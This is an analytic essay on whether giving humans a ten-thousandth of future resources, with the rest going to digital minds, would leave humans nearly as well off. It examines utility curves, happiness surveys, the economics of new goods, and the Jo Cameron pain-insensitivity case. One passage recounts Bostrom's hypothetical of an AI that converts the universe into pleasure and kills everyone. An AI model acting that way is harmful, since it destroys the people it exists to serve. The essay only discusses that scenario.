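# Whether enhanced, uploaded or ageless humans would need a larger share of resources beside digital minds

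## The proposal that a ten-thousandth of all resources would be enough for humans

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Whether any exist yet is disputed. Philosophers ask how such minds and humans should share the world's resources, because a digital mind could gain much more than a human from the same amount of energy or machinery. One proposal is that humans could keep a ten-thousandth of the resources in a very rich future economy, leave the rest to digital minds, and still live almost as well as if they had kept everything. This works only if people stop benefiting much from extra resources fairly early. That may be true of people as they are now, but it is much less obvious for people who have stopped ageing, become far more intelligent, or had their minds moved onto a computer.

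In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median estimate was a 73% chance that someone will eventually create a digital mind whose capacity for welfare at least roughly matches a human's, and a 40% chance that this happens before 2040. (A being's welfare is how well its life goes for it, and its capacity for welfare is how high or low its welfare can go, given its nature.) Respondents were then told to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. Their median estimate was that digital minds would together match the capacity for welfare of a billion humans within five years of its arrival, and of a trillion within ten. The mean estimates were much longer because a few respondents expected the growth to take centuries.

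### Super-beneficiaries and the three policies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more welfare from a unit of resources than any present human does. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build such a being.

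"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways digital minds could get more welfare from the same resources than humans do. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could multiply quickly. They could be cheap to keep alive and think thousands of times faster than a brain. They might spend more of their time in pleasant states, or feel pleasures more intense than any human brain allows. Their preferences could be very easy to satisfy, or unusually strong. They could have more of the goods that some philosophers consider valuable in themselves, like knowledge and friendship, and their designers could pick whatever size of mind yields the most welfare for its cost.

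In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers (2022) objects that copying does not belong on this list, because a huge population can produce a huge amount of welfare without any member being efficient. He is right about the definition, but the objection only slightly weakens the argument, since lower upkeep and faster thought are matters of efficiency.

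Shulman and Bostrom then compare three ways of dividing up everything a future civilisation has:

- Policy A: 100% of resources to humans.
- Policy B: 100% of resources to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C: 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom judge these by two standards. A total utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it, would like B best and find C about 99.99% as good. From what they call an ordinary human perspective, A is best, but C "may also be 90+% as desirable", because digital minds would make the world enormously rich. So it seems sensible to give up some chance of A and some chance of B for a better chance of C. One might do this as a hedge against being wrong about morality, out of respect for people with other values, or to avoid a fight.

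On the person-affecting view, morality concerns the people who exist or will exist anyway, and there is no reason to create happy new ones. This view gives no reason to choose B as long as no super-beneficiaries exist, but once they exist, they count like anybody else.

In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the three policies and the 90% estimate. They also suggest some minimum levels for humans, with decreasing confidence. Everybody should get at least a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming "posthuman". Everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. Humanity as it exists at the time should control a significant fraction of everything, for example 10%. Split among eight billion people, the 0.01% in policy C gives each person about twelve quadrillionths, which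 is above the second minimum, but the total is a thousandth of the 10% in the third. Whether it is enough for a fantastically good posthuman life depends on how much such a life requires.

### An objection from the total utilitarian's side

Bostrom suggested an earlier version of policy C in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that converts the whole accessible universe into whatever produces the most pleasure, killing everyone in the process, and proposed sparing the Milky Way for humans and animals. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, so the result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms".

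The fraction did not impress Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Sparing the Milky Way changes nothing outside the Milky Way, he argues, so what happens elsewhere is irrelevant to whether the choice is right. Inside it, the choice might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. To wave this away because the rest of the universe is large would be like excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion other people are still alive. (He admits to sharing Bostrom's preference for the preserve. He just doubts that a person who acts on it can be placing great weight on morality.)

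This objection applies to the "99.99% as good" half of the comparison, and as a point about total utilitarianism it seems correct. Someone who could simply have B, and who cared only about the sum of welfare, would have no reason to settle for C. But fractions do matter when the outcome is uncertain. If holding out for B carries some risk of ending with nothing of value, a total utilitarian should take a guaranteed C as soon as that risk exceeds one in ten thousand. Policy C therefore makes sense as a bargain or a hedge, which is how Shulman and Bostrom present it. The utilitarian half of the comparison is sound for that purpose, but the human half has problems.

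### The missing step in the argument

Shulman and Bostrom give their reasons for policy C in a few sentences. Written out in full, with one unstated step supplied, the argument goes like this:

1. Digital minds can turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can.
2. An economy with digital minds in it will be many orders of magnitude larger than today's, so that even 0.01% of it would make every human very rich by present standards.
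3. **Human welfare soon stops rising, or almost stops, as resources increase.** *(This is the premise at issue.)*
4. So humans with 0.01% of resources would be at least 90% as well off as humans with all of them.
5. The total welfare of super-beneficiaries rises in proportion to their resources, so giving up 0.01% costs a total utilitarian only about 0.01% of the possible value.
6. When people disagree or are unsure about morality, an outcome that comes close to the best by each standard is preferable to a gamble between the extremes.
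7. So policy C is preferable to a gamble between A and B.

The proposal assumes, without saying so, that human welfare soon stops rising as resources increase. Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why a very large amount of resources per human should imply that 0.01% is 90% as good for humans as 100%. He presumes they have in mind diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before, but he cannot be sure. Shulman and Bostrom hedge the estimate with "may", but it is the paper's only figure for how good the outcome would be for humans, and they give no calculation for it.

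*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives a fuller version of the reasoning, arguing that in a sufficiently rich world, a small fraction of output could "nearly max out" many values that have diminishing returns. Its example is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth. Paying for this with 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times the size of the one in 2017, which is only about six doublings. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024) makes the related point that some desires are satiable, so a grossly disproportionate share of a hugely expanded stock of resources is worth less than it sounds.

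None of this gets to 90%. Bostrom and his two colleagues also claim only that the diminishing returns hold "over reasonable expenditure brackets", and the range from owning a ten-thousandth of everything to owning everything is not a reasonable bracket.

Two different claims about the proposal are also easy to confuse. According to Mathers's *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, the compromise leaves humans "with a very high standard of living". This claim about an absolute level is easy to believe, because if digital minds make the economy more than 10,000 times larger, humans with 0.01% of it own more than they would have owned if they had all of the smaller economy. The 90% estimate is instead about how close humans would come to the best they could have had if they owned all of the larger economy. Humans could live very well by today's standards and still have only a small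 part of what they could have had with all the resources.

### A formula for lifetime welfare, and four curves

How large the fraction is depends on how quickly returns diminish. A simple formula makes this possible to work out:

**lifetime welfare = T × (b + k × u(c))**

Here T is the number of years a person lives, b is baseline happiness (the level of mood a person tends to return to after good or bad events), and k is the person's capacity for welfare. Yearly consumption, c, is measured in multiples of subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive, and u(c) is the benefit of consuming that much. The formula is crude because it treats every year of a life as alike, but economists and philosophers often accept something similar. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), for example, also multiplies expected years of life by a weight for their quality.

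Call R the value of c if humans had everything. Under policy C, each human then consumes R/10,000. Set b to zero for the moment, and suppose that T and k are the same under both policies. They then cancel, and the welfare humans get under C, as a fraction of what they would get under A, is

**u(R/10,000) ÷ u(R).**

Everything now hangs on the shape of u. The table gives this fraction for four shapes and several values of R.

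| Benefit of consumption, u(c) | R = 10⁵ | R = 10¹⁰ | R = 10²⁵ | R = 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| √c | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| ln c | 20% | 60% | 84% | 90% |
| 1 − 1/c | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If u(c) = c, returns do not diminish at all, and a ten-thousandth of the resources gives a ten-thousandth of the welfare. 

The square root does have diminishing returns, since the second million adds less than the first, as the argument for policy C requires. But humans still get only 1% of the possible welfare, however much the economy grows, because R cancels. Growth also makes no difference for any other curve of the form cᵃ with a positive exponent a. To give humans 90%, a would have to be about 0.011, which makes the curve nearly flat. So the premise that Mathers guessed at, "resources have diminishing marginal utility", is far too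 weak to support the estimate by itself.

If welfare is the natural logarithm of consumption, u(c) = ln c, every tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount of welfare. This is the curve economists most often fit to surveys of income and happiness. Going from 0.01% of resources to 100% always takes four tenfold increases. If R is 10ⁿ, humans under policy C get n − 4 of the n possible increases, so their fraction is 1 − 4/n. This reaches 90% when n is 40.

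Estimates based on two published sources put R far below 10⁴⁰. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a future society run by people "millions or even billions of times richer" than today. A billion times the consumption of someone now living at ten times subsistence is 10¹⁰ times subsistence, and the logarithmic curve then gives 60%. Counting the resources of other stars gives a much higher figure. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, whose resources could support something like 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe. Divided among eight billion people, that is roughly 10²⁵ lifetimes each. If each person could somehow use all those resources in one ordinary lifetime, the logarithmic curve would give 84%.

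That is not far short of 90%, and a defender of policy C could reasonably be content with it. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, most of those resources would only become usable over very long stretches of time, so nobody who dies at eighty could spend them. Only an extremely long-lived person could consume the wealth that makes the logarithmic curve seem to favour policy C, and for such a person T is no longer the same under both policies.

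The last curve, 1 − 1/c, describes bounded welfare, which approaches a ceiling however many resources are added. A person at ten times subsistence has 90% of the welfare that consumption can provide, and a person at a hundred times subsistence has 99%. On this curve, an R of 10⁵ is enough to support Shulman and Bostrom's 90% estimate, and a larger R would make it conservative. The estimate therefore requires welfare to have a ceiling, or to rise so slowly that it effectively has one, but it doesn't require extreme assumptions about wealth.

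Setting b to zero biases the comparison against policy C. A person with a cheerful temperament has some welfare that does not depend on consumption and is the same under either policy, so a positive b raises the fraction. The effect is modest unless b is large. With the logarithmic curve and an R of 10¹⁰, b would have to be three times the benefit of consuming everything to raise the fraction from 60% to 90%.

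### When resources can buy more than consumption

So far T and k have cancelled because they were the same under both policies. They stop cancelling if people can use resources to get more of them. Mathers points out that Bostrom raised this possibility in 2003, in an essay on what is lost by delaying the settlement of space. Bostrom conceded that wealth today does little for a person whose basic needs are met. Bill Gates, for example, does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means. But a civilisation able to settle other galaxies, Bostrom argued, may well have new ways of turning resources into welfare. It could greatly expand people's mental powers and indefinitely prolong their subjective lifespans (the amount of time their minds experience). He saw no clear reason why the returns to longer healthy life and greater mental powers must fall off sharply beyond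 some level. If they do not, access to the resources of space would be astronomically good for people alive now, and even a small chance of it would be worth a great deal to them.

This is hard to reconcile with humans being 90% satisfied by a ten-thousandth of all resources. Mathers doesn't call it a contradiction, because both the 2003 passage and the 2020 estimate are tentative. Both could also be true of different people, since the estimate is plausible for humans who consume more but otherwise stay as they are, while the 2003 passage is about humans who use their wealth to change themselves.

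In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom describe the lives that digital minds might have, free of pain and disease and full of happiness and superhuman understanding, and say that some of these advantages could be "at least partially available to enhanced or uploaded human beings". Enhancement means a change to body or mind that takes a person beyond the normal human range. An uploaded human, or emulated person, is a human mind copied from a brain and run as software. Shulman and Bostrom also write that a digital mind that pays for more hardware can run faster and so live more subjective years per calendar year. At low speeds, its gains are close to proportional to what it pays. They add that a mind that already exists can be sped up in this way. This would apply to an emulated person. In the 2023 paper, the goods that advanced AI could bring to humans include extreme longevity, cognitive enhancement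 and, for the uploaded, mental speeds orders of magnitude higher, and the 90% estimate is unchanged.

Even on the bounded curve, which favours policy C most, a smaller share of resources can mean proportionally less lifetime welfare if people can use resources to live longer. Suppose that a person uses a hundred times subsistence per year, which secures 99% of what a year of consumption can give, and puts everything else into extra years, each requiring the same amount of resources. Someone with 0.01% of the resources then gets 0.01% of the years and 0.01% of the lifetime welfare. The ceiling on welfare in each year makes no difference, because additional resources go towards more years rather than better ones.

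People could well want to spend their money like this. Forethought sees nothing incoherent in a purely self-interested person who values 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or who values having more blissful copies of themselves in the same proportion. There is also some evidence from economics. Bostrom cites the economists Hall and Jones, who argued in 2007 that as societies get richer, the benefit of further consumption falls rapidly while the value of additional years of life stays high, so they spend a growing share of income on health. If that pattern continues, very rich people would put their money into T.

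All of this assumes that the price of extra years or extra mental powers keeps rising with the amount bought, which may be false. A treatment that stops ageing could, like a vaccine, be expensive to invent but cheap to give to everybody. Humans with 0.01% of a gigantic economy could then afford it as easily as humans with all of it. T would be much longer under both policies, so it would cancel again, and the estimate would be no more or less reliable than before. An enhancement weakens the case for policy C only if people can keep buying more of it, and keep benefiting, beyond what a ten-thousandth share could pay for.

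Different changes to a person affect different parts of the formula. Getting richer changes only c, so it tests only the shape of u. Raising a person's baseline happiness changes b. Stopping ageing lengthens T, and a life of a thousand years also makes it harder to assume that the bracket is the same in every year, since the ninth century may not be as good as the first. Greatly enhanced intelligence raises k, and may also change the shape of u by giving the person new things worth buying. Anybody who enhances themselves to claim a larger share is deliberately raising k or T. Moving a mind on to a computer changes both T, now counted in subjective years, and the unit in which c is measured, because software needs electricity and hardware for subsistence instead of food and housing.

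## An unenhanced person with ever more money

If a person gets richer and changes in no other way, only the shape of u(c), the benefit of consumption, matters for policy C. The two main ways to estimate that shape are to ask people with different incomes how happy they are and to infer it from what people do with their money.

### Surveys of income and happiness

The most famous finding is that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. It distinguished two things that people call happiness. Emotional well-being is how people feel from day to day, which Gallup measured with yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt sad. Life evaluation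 is how people judge their life overall, which they rated on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Emotional well-being levelled off at around $75,000, while life evaluation kept rising into the highest income bracket, above $120,000.

If that plateau were real, and welfare consisted of pleasant feelings, policy C would be an easy choice, because a ten-thousandth of a gigantic economy would put everybody far above $75,000. But later work has mostly contradicted it. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments. They gave 1,725,994 answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, and the slope was almost the same below $80,000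 (0.109) as above it (0.110). Killingsworth suspects that the earlier yes-or-no questions hid the rise. Somebody who already answers yes cannot report being happier still, and more than 80% of higher earners' answers about positive feelings were at the maximum.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a go-between. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), reports that the plateau exists, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Their happiness rises with income up to about $100,000 and then stops, perhaps because money does little for their remaining miseries, such as bereavement or clinical depression. Most other people's happiness keeps rising steadily with income, and the happiest people's rises faster above $100,000.

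All of these effects are small. Median happiness is only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of having a headache.

In 2024 Killingsworth studied the very rich, whom ordinary surveys hardly reach. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, he compared the life satisfaction of his original sample with that of two wealthy groups from older studies. On a seven-point scale, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy close to 6. The gap between middle earners and the wealthy was nearly three times the gap between low and middle earners.

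These wealthy samples are not very good. One consists of about 2,200 multimillionaires, according to Money's *Rich People Really Are Happier Than the Rest of Us*, and CBS News put their assets at $3 million to $7.9 million. What we know about the happiness of people worth over $100 million comes largely from the other sample, 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, who studied more than 4,000 millionaires, found that only those with more than $8 million to $10 million were happier than other millionaires, and only modestly. That isn't quite the steady rise one would expect from a logarithmic relationship.

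Some evidence from outside America also points the other way. Gallup's *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness* describes a study of 164 countries in which positive emotions stopped rising at a household income of about $60,000 and life evaluation at about $95,000. Killingsworth's complaint about yes-or-no questions could explain the $60,000 figure but not the $95,000 one. By contrast, *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) used several datasets to compare people within and across countries, and found no sign of a plateau. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026), which followed 33 European countries over time, also links growth to better daily moods, though it does not claim that the growth caused them. On balance, a logarithm best describes the survey data, though there is real doubt about whether it holds at the highest incomes.

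### What the logarithm implies for policy C

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of income adds the same number of points, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 helps as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000. The survey figures span about four doublings, from $15,000 to $250,000, which makes each doubling worth roughly 1.2 points out of 100. Suppose that somebody who now scores 65 would become 4,000 times richer under policy C. That is 12 doublings, which would bring the score to about 80. Going from 0.01% of all resources to 100% takes a little over 13 more doublings, worth about 16 points, which would bring the score to about 96.

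If a score of 0 means zero welfare, policy C gives this person 83% of the possible welfare, a score of 80 instead of 96. But 0 on this scale means feeling very bad, which is presumably worse than feeling nothing. If the midpoint of 50 is the neutral level, the person has 30 points of welfare instead of 46, or 65%. Neither figure reaches the 90% that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. Both are only illustrations, because they extend a line fitted over four doublings to 25 doublings. The calculation also assumes that money caused all of the difference between rich and poor people.

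### Why surveys cannot find a ceiling

After about three more doublings, the person in this example would reach 100, the top of the scale, and the line would have to stop even though welfare might continue to rise. Another problem is that the ladder's top rung is the best possible life "for you", and what people think is possible depends on what they have heard of. A merchant in 1500 could honestly have answered 9 without having anything like the life of someone who answers 7 today.

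A straight line in the data doesn't rule out a ceiling either. The curve 1 − c^(−0.01) has a ceiling of 1, but between $15,000 and $250,000 its slope on a logarithmic chart falls by only about 3%, too little for a survey to detect. Such a distant ceiling would make little difference under policy C. If having all the resources would let humans consume 10¹⁰ times subsistence, policy C would give them 63% of the possible welfare on this curve, barely more than on the logarithm.

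The data do count against 1 − 1/c, the bounded curve that made policy C look best. On that curve each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so four doublings should have produced an obvious bend, but Killingsworth found none.

Surveys of this kind also compare people within a single society at a single time. Some of the happiness of the rich may come from being richer than their neighbours, and that part would not grow if everybody became richer together. And everyone surveyed, rich or poor, has the same range of existing products to choose from, so the results don't measure how much happier people might be if they could buy things that have not been invented yet.

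### Goods that nothing else can replace

The economist Philip Trammell thinks this second point undermines the idea of a fixed curve from consumption to welfare. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk on his preliminary work, he imagines a society with only one consumer good, horses. Its economists would probably find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a ceiling. Yet a middle-class person in a rich country today seems better off than somebody with any number of horses and nothing else. If both people were on the same curve, the modern person would have to be consuming more than an infinite amount, which makes no sense.

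Owning a million horses might feel wonderful because it would give you the rank of Genghis Khan. To exclude this benefit, Trammell supposes that everyone in the society has a million horses, so someone with that many is still middle class. His intuition is that the modern person is still better off, and it is hard to disagree.

Economists often treat new products as a problem with measuring inflation. They usually ask how much extra income would compensate someone for not having the new product. This method may work for a horse owner who is offered a smartphone, since some number of horses could be just as good. But if a new good is different enough, no amount of money to spend on horses would make up for not having it, and the method can't produce a figure.

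Trammell's alternative is to give every good its own curve, each with its own ceiling, and add them up. Let N be the range of goods that exist and C a person's total spending. If all goods have the same price, the person spreads the money evenly and spends C/N on each. Welfare is then

**U = N × [(C/N)^(1−η) − 1] ÷ (1 − η).**

The parameter η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish within each good. Trammell assumes η is greater than 1, which gives welfare a ceiling of N/(η − 1). Spending more moves a person closer to the ceiling, and only a larger N raises it.

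With η = 2, the formula becomes U = N × (1 − N/C). With one good, this is the curve 1 − 1/c again. With more goods, it gives the following.

| Range of goods, N | Spending, C | Welfare, U | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 100 |

A person who becomes ten times richer while the range of goods stays the same gains 10% in welfare. If the range also grows tenfold, so does welfare, and it can keep growing this way without limit.

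This only works for goods that are poor substitutes for each other. A loaf twice the usual size is a new product, but buying two ordinary loaves gives the same benefit. Trammell thinks the standard growth models are wrong here because they treat all new goods like bigger loaves, so that enough of the old goods can always make up for lacking the new ones. He accepts that many real products are like this, so N should include only products that are not.

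The model applies directly to policy C. Suppose again that each human could spend 10¹⁰ units if humans had all the resources, and 10⁶ if they had a ten-thousandth of them. The same goods exist in both cases. When η = 2, people who cannot afford enough of everything do best by spending two units on each of as many goods as they can and nothing on the rest.

| Range of goods, N | What a person buys under policy C | Welfare, as a fraction of policy A |
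|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 units of every good | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 10 units of every good | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 units of half the goods | 25% |
| 100,000,000 | 2 units of 0.5% of the goods | 0.25% |

So new goods alone are not a problem for policy C. They can raise the ceiling enormously, and humans with 0.01% of resources will stay close to it as long as they can afford a decent amount of each. They fall short when there are more irreplaceable goods than their small budget can cover. A hundred thousand such goods seems like a lot, since interchangeable ones, such as brands of cereal, don't count. However, the model gives every good the same price. If a single irreplaceable good were too expensive for humans with that share, they would also fall short, by however much it adds to a life.

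Someone also has to invent the goods. *Secular Satiation* (Saint-Paul, 2017) studies a similar model in which people can have enough of any one good but never enough variety. A central planner would always introduce new goods before people had enough of everything, but a market might not, because once people have all they want of the existing goods, inventors can no longer judge from prices how valuable a new one would be. Policy C might make this worse for humans, because if 99.99% of spending comes from digital minds, inventors have much more reason to design goods for digital minds than for humans.

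Some evidence from real economies fits Trammell's model. Saint-Paul cites estimates that household spending on many categories of goods stops rising at some income. Leisure services had such a limit in 1968, but it later disappeared, probably because there were more kinds of leisure to buy. Trammell points to a puzzle in finance. People avoid risky investments as if extra money would soon be almost useless to them, but they save for a richer future as if it would still be quite useful. Both behaviours make sense if people expect to have new things to buy, but also if they expect to acquire expensive habits or compete with richer neighbours. Trammell doesn't claim that new products are the main explanation.

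### Inferring welfare from the price of safety

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to measure how much welfare has grown without assuming any particular curve. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people pay, or give up in wages, to reduce their risk of death. If workers each want an extra $1,370 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them together receive $13.7 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure in 2024.

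A person who dies loses all the welfare of the years ahead. The value of a statistical life is therefore that lifetime welfare converted into dollars, and to convert it back one needs to know how much welfare an extra dollar brings. Nobody can observe this, but interest rates reveal how fast it changes. If people are content to save at 4.7% interest although they discount the future by only 1% a year, they must expect a dollar to bring them 3.7% less welfare each year. This gives the formula

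**growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate.**

In their slides, Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime welfare in the United States grew by 2.3% a year (6.0% + 1% − 4.7%) between 1940 and 2024, or about sevenfold in total. With a different estimate of the value of life, the increase is about fivefold. The conventional method, which uses a fixed curve to convert consumption growth into welfare, gives roughly a doubling. Longer lives explain little of the difference, since a 25-year-old American man could expect to live 42.5 more years in 1940 and 47.4 in 1980. Trammell and Jones think a natural explanation is that new and better goods raised the ceiling on welfare.

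They admit that the result is fragile. If the correct interest rate were four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime welfare would have fallen by more than half since 1940. In their baseline, all of the growth also comes before 1980, followed by a decline of 0.5% a year even as the internet and the smartphone arrived. That may be a fault in the data. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell warns that the recent government figure is not comparable with the earlier estimates, which covered only young men. He also lists other reasons why people might now pay more to avoid death, such as no longer believing in Heaven or judging the danger of their jobs differently. He treats the finding as a small piece of evidence for each explanation, including his own, which seems about right.

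One of Trammell and Jones's examples is Nathan Rothschild, an enormously wealthy banker who died of an infection in 1836. Nothing for sale at the time could have saved him. Antibiotics later did what no quantity of the older goods could, and almost anybody could afford them. A treatment that stops ageing, or one that makes a person far more intelligent or permanently more cheerful, would also do things that no number of houses or concerts can. Would such treatments raise the ceiling on how well off a person can be, and if so, how much would a person have to spend to get the full benefit?

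## A person whose baseline happiness is raised

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, has felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life. Her doctors noticed only when she was 66 and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that most people find very painful. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case. She often notices a burn only when she smells her own flesh, and Scotch bonnet chillies give her a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and says she has never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also forgets words mid-sentence and where she put her keys.

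Cameron is probably the best-known real person with a very high b, the baseline happiness in the formula for lifetime welfare. But a zero on these questionnaires means only that she has no symptoms, so we can't tell from it how much happier she is than an ordinary cheerful person.

### What her mutations do

The body makes a molecule called anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH breaks it down. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active, and she is also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which Habib and colleagues named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four people tested for comparison, and about three times as much of two related molecules. Her son has the deletion without the variant and feels less pain than most people, but more than she does. Her mother and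 daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally.

Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, worked out how a deletion outside the FAAH gene can reduce that gene's activity. When they cut the same stretch of DNA out of one chromosome in human kidney cells, FAAH activity fell by about half. The stretch contains a switch that boosts FAAH and the start of FAAH-OUT, which seems to protect FAAH from being chemically silenced. In Cameron's skin cells, 797 genes were more than twice as active as in other women's cells, and 348 were less than half as active. One of the overactive genes, BDNF, is involved in mood. Gene activity in skin may differ from that in the brain, but extra anandamide seems to be only part of the explanation.

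The mutations may not be the cause of Cameron's condition. Scott Alexander's *Profile: The Far Out Initiative* (2024) mentions a Twitter user who found several other people with both mutations in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and none of them was unusually resistant to pain. This analysis is unpublished, but many single-gene explanations in genetics have turned out to be wrong. It is also unclear how much of Cameron's personality comes from her mutations. *The Woman without Pain* (2020), a blog post, quotes a New Yorker profile in which Matthew Hill, one of the scientists who studied her, says that half a dozen other people with pain insensitivity have contacted him and that many of them "seemed nuts". Researchers may associate the condition with sweetness and good cheer because the first person they met with it had those traits.

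James Cox, who worked on both papers, told Scientific American's *The Case of a Woman Who Feels Almost No Pain* that pain is "an essential warning system". Cameron's hip had degenerated severely before she had it replaced, and she never felt it hurt. People with more complete forms of pain insensitivity often injure themselves, and some die in childhood. These dangers are a good reason not to abolish pain, but a weaker reason not to raise someone's mood. A person could be much happier than average and still pull a hand away from a hot stove. Anxiety is a warning system too, but there is less evidence about the effects of living without it. Cameron has survived into her seventies without anxiety, but she is only one person.

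### Why happiness tends to return to a baseline

*Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), the classic study of adaptation, compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a control group. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy, but by less than most people would guess. Psychologists explained this by saying that people get used to almost anything and drift back towards a personal baseline, so that chasing happiness is like walking on a treadmill.

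Genes have a large influence on a person's baseline happiness. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate this influence from how much more alike identical twins are. In *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, Lykken and Tellegen (1996) attributed 44% to 52% of the variation in well-being to genetic differences, and around 80% of the part that is stable over time. Family income explained no more than about 3% of the variation in well-being. A later meta-analysis by Bartels (2015), *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, gives a lower overall figure of 36%.

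Heritability describes why people differ under present conditions, so it can't show what a treatment nobody has yet received would do. Lykken and Tellegen's suggestion that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller therefore doesn't follow from their data.

Baselines also change without enhancement. Fujita and Diener (2005), in *Life Satisfaction Set Point*, followed Germans for 17 years and found that 24% of them were significantly more or less satisfied in the last five years than in the first five. Lucas (2007) found that people's life satisfaction fell when they became disabled and showed little sign of recovery. But the clearest evidence of lasting change after a particular event is of a decline.

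### Attempts to raise the baseline

Before they had heard of Cameron, drug companies were already trying to imitate part of her chemistry with drugs that block FAAH. These drugs do affect healthy people. The review *The endocannabinoid system as a putative target* describes one experiment in which taking a FAAH blocker for four days dampened the brain's response to signs of threat, and another in which taking a different one for ten days greatly reduced the body's reaction to stress.

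In 2016, six volunteers in a drug trial in Rennes, France, were hospitalized, and one of them died, after taking 50 mg a day of a FAAH inhibitor called BIA 10-2474 for several days. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without trouble, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. All other trials of FAAH inhibitors stopped. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that, after nearly 18 months, American and European regulators concluded that BIA 10-2474 was toxic because it acted on targets other than FAAH. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm.

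The trials resumed, but most of the results have been disappointing. Mayo, Gauffin and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy of elevating anandamide via inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase*, gave 100 people with post-traumatic stress disorder either a FAAH inhibitor or a placebo for 12 weeks. Everyone also received online therapy for the last eight weeks. The drug raised anandamide as intended, but symptom scores, on a scale from 0 to 80, fell by about as much with the drug (9.6 points) as with the placebo (8.6). The drug didn't help with anxiety or depression either. Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, list similar results from other trials, including one in which depression scores fell by 6.5 points with the drug and 6.1 with the placebo. However, *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions*, another review,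 reports that these drugs reduced social anxiety.

The Far Out Initiative's *An Update* (2026) explains why the organisation, founded in 2023 to reproduce Cameron's condition in other people and in farm animals, has given up on its original plan. One drug raised anandamide about tenfold, far more than Cameron's 70%, but did not usefully reduce arthritis pain. This is strong evidence that raising anandamide in the blood is not enough. The Initiative also argues that no drug could give an adult Cameron's brain, because hers developed under unusual chemical conditions from before birth. That argument is plausible but untested. If it is right, a treatment that reproduced her condition would have to begin in the embryo and could not help anyone already alive. The Initiative now wants to aim ultrasound at particular brain circuits instead.

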